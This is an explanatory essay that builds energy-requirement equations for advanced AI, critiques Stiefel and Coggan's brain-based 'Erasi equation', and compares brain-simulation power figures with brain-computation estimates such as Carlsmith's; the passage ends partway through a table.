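# Estimating the energy requirements of advanced AI from first principles

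## What is an energy-requirement equation, and what must be specified before one can be written?

An energy-requirement equation is a formula that gives the power or energy a specified AI system would need, as a product or sum of estimated inputs. Usually nobody has built the system yet, so the estimator can't measure its consumption and has to calculate it from how much computation the system would do and how much electricity each unit of computation would use. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what the numbers refer to, rather than in the arithmetic.

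### Power, energy and the units of computation

Power is the rate at which energy is used. Energy is measured in joules and power in watts, and one watt is one joule per second. Electricity bills use the kilowatt-hour (kWh), which is the energy a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour, or 3.6 million joules. According to *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* (2020), 1,000 kWh would run a human brain for six years or train BERT, an early language model, for 80 hours on 64 graphics chips. The energy is the same in both cases, but the brain draws 20 W and the chips together draw about 12,500 W.

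For scale, the brain uses 12 W according to Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, or 20 W according to Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*. An average American household uses about 10,500 kWh of electricity a year, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Energy use in homes*, which is an average of 1.2 kilowatts. A large power station delivers around one gigawatt (GW, a billion watts), enough for about 830,000 such households. Total US generating capacity is about 1,250 GW, according to Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*. World energy supply, which includes oil for cars and gas for boilers as well as electricity, passed 600 exajoules (6 × 10^20 joules) in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). That is an average of about 1.9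 × 10^13 W over the year.

Humanity uses roughly twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more power than one brain. An error of three orders of magnitude is the difference between one power station and most of the American grid.

The amount of computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The legal definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, part of the EU's AI Act, is a little wider and includes assignments as well as arithmetic. The rate of computation is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, which relates to FLOP as watts relate to joules.

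The AI systems considered here are mostly large language models, which produce text by predicting one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which a US commission wrote for Congress, splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believe" and "able". A model's parameters are the learned numbers that turn input into output. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts, and only these active parameters count when estimating computation. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, stores 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token, according to *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

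Training makes a model by adjusting its parameters using a large amount of data, and inference is running the finished model. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives about 10^26 FLOP for a recent frontier training run and about 10^14 for one chatbot reply, so one training run takes as much computation as about a trillion replies. Litowitz and colleagues describe training as a one-time burst and inference as a continuous flow. This is why people tend to quote training in units of energy and inference in units of power.

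### The general identity

Nearly every equation of this kind is a version of one identity:

power = (computation per second ÷ sustained efficiency) × copies

energy = power × time

Here "computation per second" is the computation one copy of the system does, in FLOP/s. Sustained efficiency is the useful FLOP obtained per joule drawn from the grid, which accounts for the energy used by idle hardware, data movement and cooling. Dividing FLOP per second by FLOP per joule gives joules per second, or watts, and the number of copies has no units. One copy that does 10^15 FLOP/s at 10^12 FLOP per joule therefore draws 1,000 W, a bit less than the average American household.

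The energy needed for a training run is total FLOP divided by sustained efficiency, so the equation doesn't require a speed. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) calculates that a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP at 10^12 FLOP per joule uses 3 × 10^14 joules, or about 83 gigawatt-hours. The average power depends on the deadline, and is about 39 megawatts if the run must finish in ninety days or 116 megawatts if it must finish in thirty.

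The identity can also be used in reverse, to find how much computing a given power supply can support. Sharma multiplies the power a civilisation has by the fraction it can spare for computing, then by efficiency, to get the FLOP/s it could sustain. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate inference, does a similar calculation in tokens, dividing the power that reaches the computers by joules per token to get tokens per second. It also sets a separate ceiling for how much computing the installed chips can do, and the lower ceiling determines output. An energy-requirement equation covers only the power ceiling, so a system can have all the electricity it needs and still lack the chips.

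The formula holds by definition, because sustained efficiency is the computation done divided by the energy drawn. It carries no information until someone puts numbers in, and all the disagreement is about those inputs.

### What has to be settled first

Stiefel and Coggan admit that an artificial superintelligence (a system far more intelligent than people) is hard to define, since none exists yet. They argue that the details don't matter for energy. A car is different from an ox, but the work needed to pull a cart a given distance is the same for both. This is true, but only because the cart and the distance are already specified. Even then, the ox and the car need very different amounts of fuel, and the fuel is what an energy requirement describes.

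An energy-requirement equation for an AI system must start from the tasks the system will do. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* gives an unusually definite description of a future system, which can take on jobs lasting hours, days or weeks and finish them on its own, "in the way a smart employee would". Without a description like this, we can't choose a model size, and a count of tokens means little. *Position* likewise says that the token output of existing systems is comparable only at a fixed quality and a fixed standard of service, since a small model and a large one can each produce a million tokens without doing the same work.

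At a fixed efficiency, the power a simulation needs is proportional to its speed. Stiefel and Coggan cite a detailed simulation of 10 million neurons of mouse cortex that drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to cover one second of the animal's life, about 3 × 10^4 times slower than real time. Running it in real time at the same efficiency would use the same energy per simulated second but draw about 8 GW, more than the largest power station in the United States can generate (around 7 GW, according to Ostrovsky).

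The number of copies multiplies power in the same way. Amodei has in mind millions of instances of one model, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. An estimate for a single machine answering one question at a time will be millions of times smaller, yet both could fairly count as estimates of the power needs of "advanced AI".

An estimator can also include training or leave it out. Epoch AI reports that training runs for models comparable to GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in early 2025, drew 20 to 25 megawatts for about three months. It also estimates that answering a billion ChatGPT messages a day took about 12.5 megawatts. At those rates, inference would use more energy than the training run after five or six months, so training's share of the total depends on how long the model stays in service. "Training" can also cover more than the final run. Ostrovsky shows estimates for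 three AI companies in which the final run accounts for less than a quarter of spending on research and development computing, and experiments and abandoned models account for much of the rest.

The last choice is the boundary, which determines what energy use the equation counts. It can be drawn at the chip. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026), which estimates inference energy from a count of operations, uses figures for the chip and its memory and states that they are not figures for the wall plug. The boundary can also be drawn where the cable enters the building, which adds cooling and power conversion (engineers express this overhead as a ratio, power usage effectiveness). Or it can include manufacture. TSMC, the company that makes most of the world's AI chips, used an average of 2.7 GW in 2023, which Epoch AI judges to be roughly comparable to the draw of the graphics chips it made that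 year. But those chips run for several years, and much of TSMC's electricity goes into other products, so manufacture probably adds much less than running the chips does.

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.14 watt-hours at the AI chips, or 0.24 watt-hours including the host computers, idle reserve machines and building overhead. An assistant handling one such prompt every minute, day and night, would draw 8.4 W measured at the chips, which is less than a brain, or 14.4 W measured at the building, which is about the same as a brain. At ten prompts a minute, with the same model and the same energy per prompt, the two figures become 84 W and 144 W.

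In practice, efficiency depends partly on speed. Elsworth and colleagues note that operators process prompts in batches, and that small batches reduce waiting time while large ones save energy. Demanding faster replies therefore tends to raise the joules per token as well as the tokens per second, so an efficiency figure taken from a slow service will understate the energy per token of a fast one.

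An energy figure is close to useless for comparison without a stated boundary, meaning the parts of the system it covers. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that an average ChatGPT prompt uses about 0.34 watt-hours. Elsworth and colleagues object that he gave neither a method nor a boundary.

### Three ways of filling it in

One approach is to scale up from the brain. Stiefel and Coggan's "Erasi equation" multiplies the brain's power in watts by how much less efficient computers are, then by the number of brains the system has to match.

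Another method is to count a model's operations. A language model performs roughly two FLOP per active parameter for each token it generates, so we can calculate FLOP/s from the number of active parameters and the token rate, then use data about the chips to convert this to energy. Epoch AI used this method to estimate that a typical ChatGPT query uses about 0.3 watt-hours.

The remaining approach is to calculate a physical minimum. The Landauer limit is the least heat that erasing one bit of information can release. From it, Litowitz and colleagues derive a minimum of about 3.4 × 10^-20 joules per token, compared with roughly 1.8 joules in practice. This minimum limits how efficient ordinary computing could ever be, but it is so far below actual use that it is a very poor estimate of what a system will use.

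Scaling from the brain and counting operations both rely on an assumption about intelligence rather than energy. The first assumes that a machine must do as much computing as a brain to be as intelligent, and the second assumes that a model of the chosen size can do the chosen tasks. An error in either assumption carries directly into the energy estimate.

Some people use the results to make claims about feasibility. Stiefel and Coggan conclude that energy alone makes a superintelligence highly unlikely on current computer architectures. Before their paper, *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) discussed an earlier claim that a computer equal to the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts (10^13 W), within a factor of two of all the power humanity then used. Others use the results to make forecasts. Litowitz and colleagues calculate that 326 terawatt-hours, a high projection of US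 electricity use by AI in 2028, would be enough for about 6.5 × 10^17 tokens a year at current efficiency.

Planners of data centres and power grids need the same calculations, but with much less room for error. Ostrovsky writes that if trends continue, training a frontier model could require 10 GW by the end of the decade, which is more than any single American power station supplies, and that companies could then link several sites by fibre-optic cable. An error of a factor of two would ruin such a plan but barely affect a feasibility claim with a millionfold margin.

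### A running example

The example here is a hypothetical model with 10^12 active parameters, running as a million copies that each produce 100 tokens per second. The model is large by present standards. *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026), a paper on AI in education, assumes about 10^11 active parameters for today's best models. The full specification follows.

| Choice | Running example |
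|---|---|
| Tasks | Whatever work at a computer a language model with 10^12 active parameters can do |
| Speed | 100 tokens per second for each copy |
| Copies | 1,000,000, all working at once |
| Training | A separate sum, in joules, outside the power figure |
| Boundary | Electricity entering the data centre; no manufacture |

At three-quarters of a word per token, each copy writes 75 words a second. This is about thirty times as fast as someone talking at 150 words a minute, which is within Amodei's range. Together the copies produce 10^8 tokens a second, or 8.6 × 10^12 a day. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that the world's AI output in mid-2024 was around 10^12 tokens a day, and cite an estimate of 10^13 to 10^14 a day for a year later.

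## Can the human brain's power use tell us what an AI would need?

Scaling up from the brain looks like the easiest way to estimate an AI's power needs, because it requires neither a model size nor a token rate. The brain is a working example of general intelligence, and physiologists know roughly how much power it draws. If we also knew how much more energy a computer needs for the same job, we could multiply the two numbers. Stiefel and Coggan do this with what they call the Erasi equation, from "Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence":

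E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

E_ASI and E_brain are both powers, measured in watts, despite the letter E. The other inputs have no units. The factor f is how many times more energy a computer uses than a brain for the same computation, G is the number of human brains the system has to match, and s is the margin by which it has to beat them.

Stiefel and Coggan compare their formula to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of technological civilisations in the galaxy, and invite readers to put in their own values. They were less tentative about the answer, and wrote of a "hard limit" in their preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*. They dropped the word "hard" from the version they published as a perspective article in October 2023, but their conclusion is much the same.

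### How Stiefel and Coggan fill in the equation

The derivation uses 12 W for E_brain. Finding f requires a computer that does what a brain does, and the one chosen is a simulation by the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to rebuild a mouse brain in software with its cells, circuits and some of its molecules. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million neurons took more than eight hours at 270 kW and about 1.46 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The rest of the derivation has four steps.

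1. A whole mouse brain has about 10^8 neurons, ten times as many as the simulation, so simulating it would take 2.7 MW.
2. A human brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so simulating it would take 2.7 GW.
3. Dividing this by the brain's 12 W gives the relative inefficiency of computers, which Stiefel and Coggan print as 9 × 10^8.
4. The simulation ran about 3 × 10^4 times slower than life. Keeping up with a real brain would take that many times more power, so f becomes 2.7 × 10^13.

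They set G to 8 × 10^9, the world's population in 2022, reasoning that people are social animals and that groups solve problems individuals can't. They also offer a "much more optimistic" alternative in which the machine has to surpass only one person, so G is 1.

Stiefel and Coggan base the margin s on the common analogy that a superintelligence would be to humans what humans are to the great apes. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, so they set s to 3.

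With all of humanity to match, the equation gives

12 W × 2.7 × 10^13 × 8 × 10^9 × 3 = 7.8 × 10^24 W

and with a single person to match it gives 9.7 × 10^14 W. American power stations could generate about 1.2 × 10^12 W when they wrote. They describe the requirement as between a thousand and a trillion times that, and conclude that no superintelligence will emerge without "radical engineering advances".

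### Checking the arithmetic

The third step contains an arithmetic error. Dividing 2.7 GW by 12 W gives 2.25 × 10^8, and the printed 9 × 10^8 is four times too large. The correction for speed multiplies this by 28,800, the number of seconds in eight hours, so f should be about 6.5 × 10^12 instead of 2.7 × 10^13. With the corrected f, the two results become 1.9 × 10^24 W and 2.3 × 10^14 W.

This doesn't change the conclusion. The single-brain figure falls from about 800 times American generating capacity to about 190 times, and the figure for all of humanity is still more than a trillion times too big.

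A more interesting thing happens when we write the steps out together. f is the simulation's power divided by the brain's power, and the equation then multiplies f by the brain's power again. The 12 W cancels. What remains is

270 kW × 10^4 × 28,800 = 7.8 × 10^13 W

for each brain, and this number is the same whether the brain draws 12 W, 20 W or 500 W. Anyone who prefers 20 W has to lower f to 3.9 × 10^12, and gets the same answer as before.

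Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) repeat the original finding in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*. They put the brain's power use at 20 W rather than 12 W, which doesn't change the finding, and mention that the Blue Brain Project has disbanded.

In their 2023 paper, Stiefel and Coggan point out that the brain spends some of its energy on building and maintaining itself, so its computing alone uses less than 12 W and computers are even less efficient relative to it. That is a fair point about f, but it can't raise E_ASI, because the smaller E_brain exactly cancels the larger f.

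The Erasi equation begins with the brain's power use but doesn't depend on it. It multiplies the energy use of one particular simulation by 10,000 to reach human size, by 28,800 to reach real time, and by the number of brains.

### The two numbers inside f

That power is the computation needed per brain divided by the efficiency of the hardware. At human size, the simulation would need 1.46 × 10^19 FLOP/s to run at its original slow pace and about 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP/s to run 28,800 times faster. The hardware did 1.46 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 270 kW, or 5.4 × 10^9 FLOP per joule. Dividing 4.2 × 10^23 by 5.4 × 10^9 gives 7.8 × 10^13 W again.

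These are different kinds of number. The 5.4 × 10^9 FLOP per joule describes one machine, and newer machines do better. Stiefel and Coggan report that Frontier, the fastest supercomputer when they wrote, did 1.685 × 10^18 FLOP/s on 21 MW, which is 8 × 10^10 FLOP per joule. Moving the simulation to hardware like that would cut the energy estimate by a factor of 15, if the software ran equally well on it.

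The figure of 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP/s is an assumption about how much computing it takes to equal a brain, so new chips will not change it. It is very uncertain, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) quotes a range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, depending on how much biological detail turns out to matter.

It may also overstate how much arithmetic the Blue Brain simulation did. The whole Blue Brain computer could do about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s and drew around 400 kW. The simulation used about two thirds of that power, and 1.46 × 10^15 FLOP/s is about three quarters of that speed, so the figure looks like the capacity of the part of the machine in use rather than a count of the operations it performed. Zanichelli and colleagues say that memory and the links between chips, rather than raw processing power, are now the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating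 mammalian brains. If the processors spent most of those eight hours waiting for data, the simulation did far less arithmetic than 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP/s implies.

### What the brain spends its power on

The brain runs almost entirely on glucose, so physiologists can work out its power use from how much glucose it takes from the blood. A textbook value is about 5.5 milligrams a minute for each 100 grams of brain. A 1,400-gram brain therefore takes up about 77 milligrams a minute, and burning glucose at that rate releases about 1,200 joules a minute, or 20 W. Scanners can also map glucose use across the brain, as Chiel and colleagues illustrate.

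Stiefel and Coggan don't say where their 12 W figure comes from. Cells capture only about half of the energy in glucose in usable form, so the lower published figures may count only usable energy. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle did this explicitly in 1989, when he estimated the brain's capacity from 10 W of usable energy.

Anders Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* breaks down the brain's energy use with figures from a 2003 paper by Peter Lennie. Neurons use 28 per cent of the energy to maintain the voltage across their membranes at rest, and glia, the cells that support them, use another 10 per cent to do the same. The electrical spikes that neurons send to each other take about 13 per cent. Releasing and recycling the chemicals that carry signals across synapses, together with moving calcium, takes about 1 per cent. Chiel and colleagues, however, list synaptic activity among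 the largest uses of energy by neurons. The two accounts may be compatible if the 1 per cent excludes pumping ions back after a synapse has received a signal.

We can also estimate the brain's power use by adding up the energy of individual spikes and synaptic signals. Sandberg describes a calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier, who assumed 10^11 neurons that each fire once a second at 10^-10 joules per spike, for a total of 10 W. He added another 10 W for 10^15 synapses that each receive one signal a second at 10^-14 joules per signal. The sum matches the measured 20 W, but the agreement is partly luck, because spikes would account for only about 2.6 W on Lennie's breakdown.

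Energy budgets like this limit how much computation a brain can do. By Lennie's estimate, the brain would exceed its normal energy use if its neurons fired more than 3.1 times a second on average, so only a small fraction of them can be active at any moment.

The Landauer limit gives a looser bound. At body temperature it is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, so 20 W is enough for at most 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second. Sandberg gets 1.6 × 10^22, but only because his value for the Landauer limit is less than half the correct one. The Erasi equation's 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP/s is about 60 times larger than 7 × 10^21, and a single FLOP on ordinary hardware erases many bits, so the brain can't be doing that much irreversible arithmetic on 20 W. Reversible operations aren't subject to the Landauer limit, but a membrane that constantly leaks and recharges doesn't look very reversible. Most of the 4.2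 × 10^23 must therefore be the computer's overhead in imitating cells, and a machine that did the brain's job in some other way might not have that overhead.

### Does equal intelligence need equal computation?

The Erasi equation relies on three assumptions to get from a simulated mouse cortex to a superintelligence. The first is that a machine as intelligent as a person has to do as much computing as a person's brain. The second is that a detailed simulation shows how much computing the brain does. The third is that a superintelligence has to match everyone alive at the same time.

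Stiefel and Coggan explicitly assume that two systems can be equally intelligent only if they carry out computations of the same complexity at the same rate. They rule out shortcuts through clever programming, writing that clever algorithms are "neither robust, flexible nor adaptable and therefore not truly intelligent".

Sandberg had already objected to this in 2016, in reply to an earlier estimate. He thinks the energy a task takes depends on the level at which a system carries it out. Adding up a list of a thousand numbers takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour. The person's neurons do a vast amount of signalling in that hour, but very little of it is addition, because human thought handles numbers slowly and redundantly, and the brain is doing much else at the same time. A machine that copied the neurons would have to do all of that signalling too. Sandberg adds that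 artificial networks can directly perform some operations that brains can at best approximate, such as sending errors backwards through a network to train it. He concludes that the brain's energy use proves only that a system that efficient can exist. Other systems might do the same mental tasks with much less energy, or much more.

Stiefel and Coggan would reply that arithmetic isn't intelligence. They grant that computers became superhuman at chess long ago, but they class chess, maze navigation and written text as limited domains that don't count. This makes their assumption very hard to test, because whenever a machine does an intellectual task with less computing than a brain uses, they can say the task was too narrow. Only a finished general intelligence would settle the matter. They may be right about what general intelligence requires, but the only evidence they offer is the complexity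 of neurons.

They also call their figure a lower bound on the brain's computing, because the Blue Brain simulation left out a good deal of biology, including parts of how synapses change and how glia behave, and adding it would require more computation. That reasoning holds if all of that biology is computation the brain needs in order to think. If much of it is just how living cells happen to work, a simulation overstates the brain's computing, and a more detailed simulation overstates it more. Similarly, when engineers simulate the circuits of a new chip before making it, the simulation runs far slower than the chip will, and they don't treat its operation count as a measure of the arithmetic the chip can do.

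Sandberg gives an example of how much computation a more abstract neuron model can save. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the ion currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about 1,200 FLOP to advance one piece of a neuron by a millisecond. A simpler model by the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP. If the simpler model captures the behaviour that matters, it reduces the computation by about two orders of magnitude, and Sandberg expects special-purpose hardware to bring a further saving of one or two orders of magnitude. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, most simulations update every neuron and synapse at every time step, typically every 0.1 milliseconds, but updating them only when a spike arrives could reduce the computation by a few orders of magnitude.

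Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection and distinguish "simulation" from "emulation". By simulation they mean a copy with precise biological detail, and by emulation a machine that does the same work without it. (Zanichelli and colleagues use the words nearly the other way round. Their emulation reproduces the brain's internal workings, while their simulation only has to match its outputs.) Stiefel and Coggan agree that nobody needs to reproduce every detail of a brain. But they argue that each neuron's response to its inputs would still have to be about as complex as the real thing, and that networks of "point neurons", which treat each cell as a single unit with no shape, "will certainly not suffice". They say that an emulation might be 1,000 times more efficient, but that this would only reduce the energy problem, not solve it.

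For a single brain, Stiefel and Coggan's own numbers don't support their claim that any reasonable set of assumptions leads to an answer orders of magnitude above what a large industrialised country uses. In their optimistic case, with their own allowance for emulation, dividing 9.7 × 10^14 W by 1,000 gives 9.7 × 10^11 W, which is less than the 1.2 × 10^12 W of American capacity they compare it with. Correcting the arithmetic lowers the result to 2.3 × 10^11 W, about a fifth of that capacity. A machine that used this much power would still be extremely expensive.

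The estimate therefore depends heavily on the requirement to match eight billion people, which multiplies everything else by 8 × 10^9. Stiefel and Coggan are right that science and technology come from groups, but most of what eight billion brains do at any moment is seeing, walking, processing the day's events and solving problems that millions of other brains are also solving. A machine doesn't need to duplicate all of that to outperform humanity in a field such as physics. Stiefel and Coggan admit that a group's output doesn't scale in proportion to its size, but they still multiply by the number of people. Their own definition of a superintelligence requires only a system "significantly more intelligent than humans".

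The ape analogy doesn't need the multiplication either. If a threefold difference in brain size separates one human from one chimpanzee, then a machine with the computing capacity of three human brains fits the analogy, with G = 1 and s = 3. Setting G to 8 × 10^9 while keeping s at 3 would require the computing capacity of 24 billion brains.

### Krauss's 10 terawatts and IBM's cat

Sandberg was answering an estimate by the physicist Lawrence Krauss that a computer equal to a human mind would need more than 10 TW. In *What, Me Worry?*, Krauss (2015) compared this with about 10 W for the brain, a ratio of 10^12. He assumed that computer efficiency doubles every three years, so closing the gap would take 40 doublings, or about 120 years.

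Krauss calls this a simple thought experiment and doesn't derive the 10 TW. Sandberg tried to reconstruct it by assuming that the average computer operation uses 25 nanojoules, in which case 10 TW would support 4 × 10^20 operations a second. Graphics chips used less energy per operation, so with them it would support about 10^22. He notes that this is more than most estimates of the brain's capacity, and that the one comparable estimate he knows of rests on the idea that individual protein molecules may do computing. He also points out that if a brain did 10^22 operations a second, a graphics chip of the time would have about 10^-11 of a brain's capacity, yet such chips could already transcribe speech fairly well.

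The figure of 25 nanojoules per operation seems too high. In an older post on the blog where he first published *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg estimated that the world's general-purpose computers performed about 10^20 operations a second and used about one petawatt-hour (10^15 watt-hours) a year, while the world generated 22 petawatt-hours of electricity. One petawatt-hour a year is 0.11 TW, or about 1 nanojoule per operation. To get 25 nanojoules, we have to divide the whole world's electricity by the computers' operations, and the later essay does say that computers draw 2.5 TW, which is 22 petawatt-hours a year. With the lower figure of 0.11 TW, Krauss's 10 TW would power about 9 × 10^21 operations a second even on average hardware. That makes the brain implied by his figure even larger, which supports Sandberg's complaint that it is too big.

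*AHaH Computing* (Nugent and Molter, 2014) gives a much smaller estimate. It starts from IBM's 2009 simulation of about as many neurons as a cat's cortex has, which ran on 147,456 processors. Assuming 20 W per processor, or 2.9 MW in total, the paper calculates that simulating the human cortex in real time would take over 7 GW.

We can check this roughly from other figures. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports that the IBM simulation had 1.6 billion neurons and ran about 643 times slower than real time for each spike per second in the neurons' average firing rate. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, according to *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). At an average of one spike per second, simulating ten times as many neurons 643 times faster would raise the power from 2.9 MW to about 19 GW. That is close enough to 7 GW for an estimate of this kind.

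Nugent and Molter also scale up an artificial network with a billion connections, which Google trained on YouTube videos using 16,000 processor cores. They calculate that a version with as many connections as the human neocortex would need 48 GW. This is a looser comparison, because the network spent three days learning to recognise images and was not designed to run at a brain's speed.

The estimates for simulating one human brain in real time are therefore 78 TW from the Blue Brain simulation, 10 TW from Krauss and 7 GW from IBM's simulation. The highest is about 11,000 times the lowest. Most of the gap comes from the level of detail. The IBM neurons were single points with a few variables each, while the Blue Brain neurons had branches, ion channels and internal chemistry. Krauss doesn't specify a model, so his number could correspond to almost any level of detail. Part of the gap also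 comes from counting different things. The IBM extrapolation covers only the cortex, which has less than a fifth of the brain's neurons, while the Erasi equation treats every neuron in the brain as if it were a cortical one. Better hardware can't explain the gap, because the IBM run is old yet gives the lowest figure. Sandberg says of such estimates that you can get "any answer you want" by choosing a number of operations for the brain and calculating the energy they would need.

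### What newer simulations cost

Several groups have run much larger or faster brain simulations since the Erasi paper, and their energy use varies even more widely than the three estimates above.

The closest successor to the Blue Brain run is a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. It has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected brain regions (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). Each neuron consists of hundreds of interacting compartments, according to GeekWire, and the full machine needed no more than 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Blue Brain needed about 30,000 seconds per simulated second.

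That is roughly a thousand times faster, but it uses only about eight times less energy, because Fugaku is a much bigger machine. Fugaku draws roughly 30 MW at full load, so 32 seconds takes about 10^9 joules, compared with 7.8 × 10^9 joules for the Blue Brain simulation. Scaled to 10^11 neurons, the Fugaku simulation would draw about 10 TW, which happens to match Krauss's figure.

The operation count changed much more. Feng and colleagues give an estimated speed of 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the Fugaku run, under 2 per cent of what the machine achieves on the standard benchmark. Scaled to a human brain in real time, that is about 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP/s, nearly 200 times less than the figure used in the Erasi equation, although this model also has finely branched neurons. The two models are not identical, but the difference supports the suspicion that the Blue Brain number describes the hardware's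 capacity rather than the computation it actually performed.

Researchers have measured, at the wall socket, the power used to simulate simple neurons. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) collects results from groups that simulated the same model, a patch of cortex beneath one square millimetre of surface with about 100,000 point neurons. It compares the energy used per synaptic event, meaning one signal arriving at one synapse. In 2018 an ordinary computer cluster needed 9.9 microjoules per event. By 2023 a system of 35 programmable chips needed 0.048 microjoules and ran 20 times faster than real time, and a single consumer graphics card needed 0.074 microjoules. Because the model stayed the same, the whole 200-fold improvement came from hardware and software.

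The patch produces about 960 million synaptic events per simulated second, so the 2023 record equals 46 joules per simulated second. The table compares these simulations by energy use per neuron per simulated second.

| System | Neurons | Power | Seconds of computing per second of brain time | Joules per neuron per second of brain time | Power for 10^11 neurons in real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
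| Blue Brain, mouse cortex | Detailed | 270 kW | 28,800 | 780 | 78 TW |
| Fugaku, mouse cortex | Detailed | About 30 MW | 32 | About 100 | About 10 TW |
| IBM, cat-scale cortex | Simple | 2.9 MW, assumed | 643 | 1.2 | 120 GW |
| Patch of cortex, 2023 record | Simple | 0.9 kW | 0.05 | 0.0005 | About 50 MW |
| Human brain | Living | 20 W | 1 | 2 × 10^-10 | About 20 W |

In the Blue Brain row, computers are about 4 × 10^12 times less efficient than a 20 W brain, and in the row for the 2023 record they are about two million times less efficient. Both figures describe silicon chips simulating mammalian cortex, so f depends more on which model the programmers chose than on computers in general.

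The 50 MW estimate is certainly too low for a real machine, because it assumes that power per neuron would stay the same in a brain a million times bigger than the patch. Much of the work in large simulations is carrying spikes between processors. Feng and colleagues have simulated 86 billion simple neurons with 100 trillion synapses, the full human number, on China's LineShine supercomputer. The average message between processes was only 357 bytes, too short to use the network efficiently, so they had to redesign the communication. Even then, the simulation sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1 per cent of the machine's benchmark speed. They give no power figure for the run, but TOP500, which ranks the world's supercomputers, lists the whole machine at 42 MW, so the run drew at most roughly that much. The power needed to simulate the brain in real time would depend on how much slower than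 a living brain the simulation ran.

None of the simulations in the table has done a task that requires intelligence, so their figures can't be read as low and high estimates of the energy intelligence needs. The LineShine model can't learn, because its synapses are fixed. Anton Arkhipov, one of the leaders of the Fugaku project, told GeekWire that his team's model also lacks the brain's ability to rewire itself, and that running a brain model doesn't prove it is complete or accurate. Stiefel and Coggan can reasonably say that point neurons may never be enough. But the Blue Brain simulation they use as their standard hasn't shown that 780 joules per neuron is enough either, or that it is necessary.

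For the running example of a million copies, we would have to decide how many brains to count each copy as. Counting each copy as one brain gives 5 × 10^13 W for the simulation in the table that uses the least power and 7.8 × 10^19 W for the one that uses the most. Neither calculation uses the copy's 10^12 active parameters or its 100 tokens per second, the only things we have specified about its computing.

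## How much computation would the system have to do?

Simulating a brain's cells may take far more computation than matching what the brain can do. Someone who needs a FLOP/s figure for an energy-requirement equation can instead estimate how much computation would be enough to do everything a brain does, by any method, or choose a design for the AI and count its operations.

### Carlsmith's estimate for the brain

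A brain-equivalent is the number of FLOP/s that an estimator assumes is enough to match one human brain at its tasks. Estimators often take the number from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to forecast when AI would match people. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods of estimating the number.

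Carlsmith gives most weight to an estimate based on the brain's mechanisms. A process inside a cell affects what the brain can do only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals can ignore the rest of the chemistry. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. If each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, the synapses receive a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second. Simple models need about 1 FLOP to compute a spike's effect on the receiving neuron, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case learning and other complications require more. Multiplying the spikes per second by the FLOPs per spike gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

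This estimate leaves out the brain's slower signals, but he doubts they would add much. For example, a neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release one packet of the larger signalling molecules (neuropeptides). If glia needed as much computation per cell as neurons, the total would still be less than twice as large.

Another method is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scale up. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, needs about 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise around ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith then guesses how much of the brain this job occupies and how much more computation the classifier would need to be as good as a person. His middle guesses are 1 per cent of the visual cortex (0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons) and 100 times more computation, which together give 10^15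 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he calls these guesses "very made-up".

The last two methods use the brain's energy supply and its wiring. The energy method converts the Landauer limit for a 20 W brain into a maximum number of FLOP/s. This isn't a strict upper bound on the brain, because the brain may not do anything that resembles a FLOP. The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information, and assumes that their computing power is proportional to that speed. Carlsmith didn't check the figures for this method closely.

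| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Counting mechanisms | 1 to 100 FLOP per spike at a synapse | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Counting mechanisms | A neural network that imitates one cortical neuron in detail | 10^21 |
| Known algorithms | Edge and motion detection in the retina | 10^12 to 10^15 |
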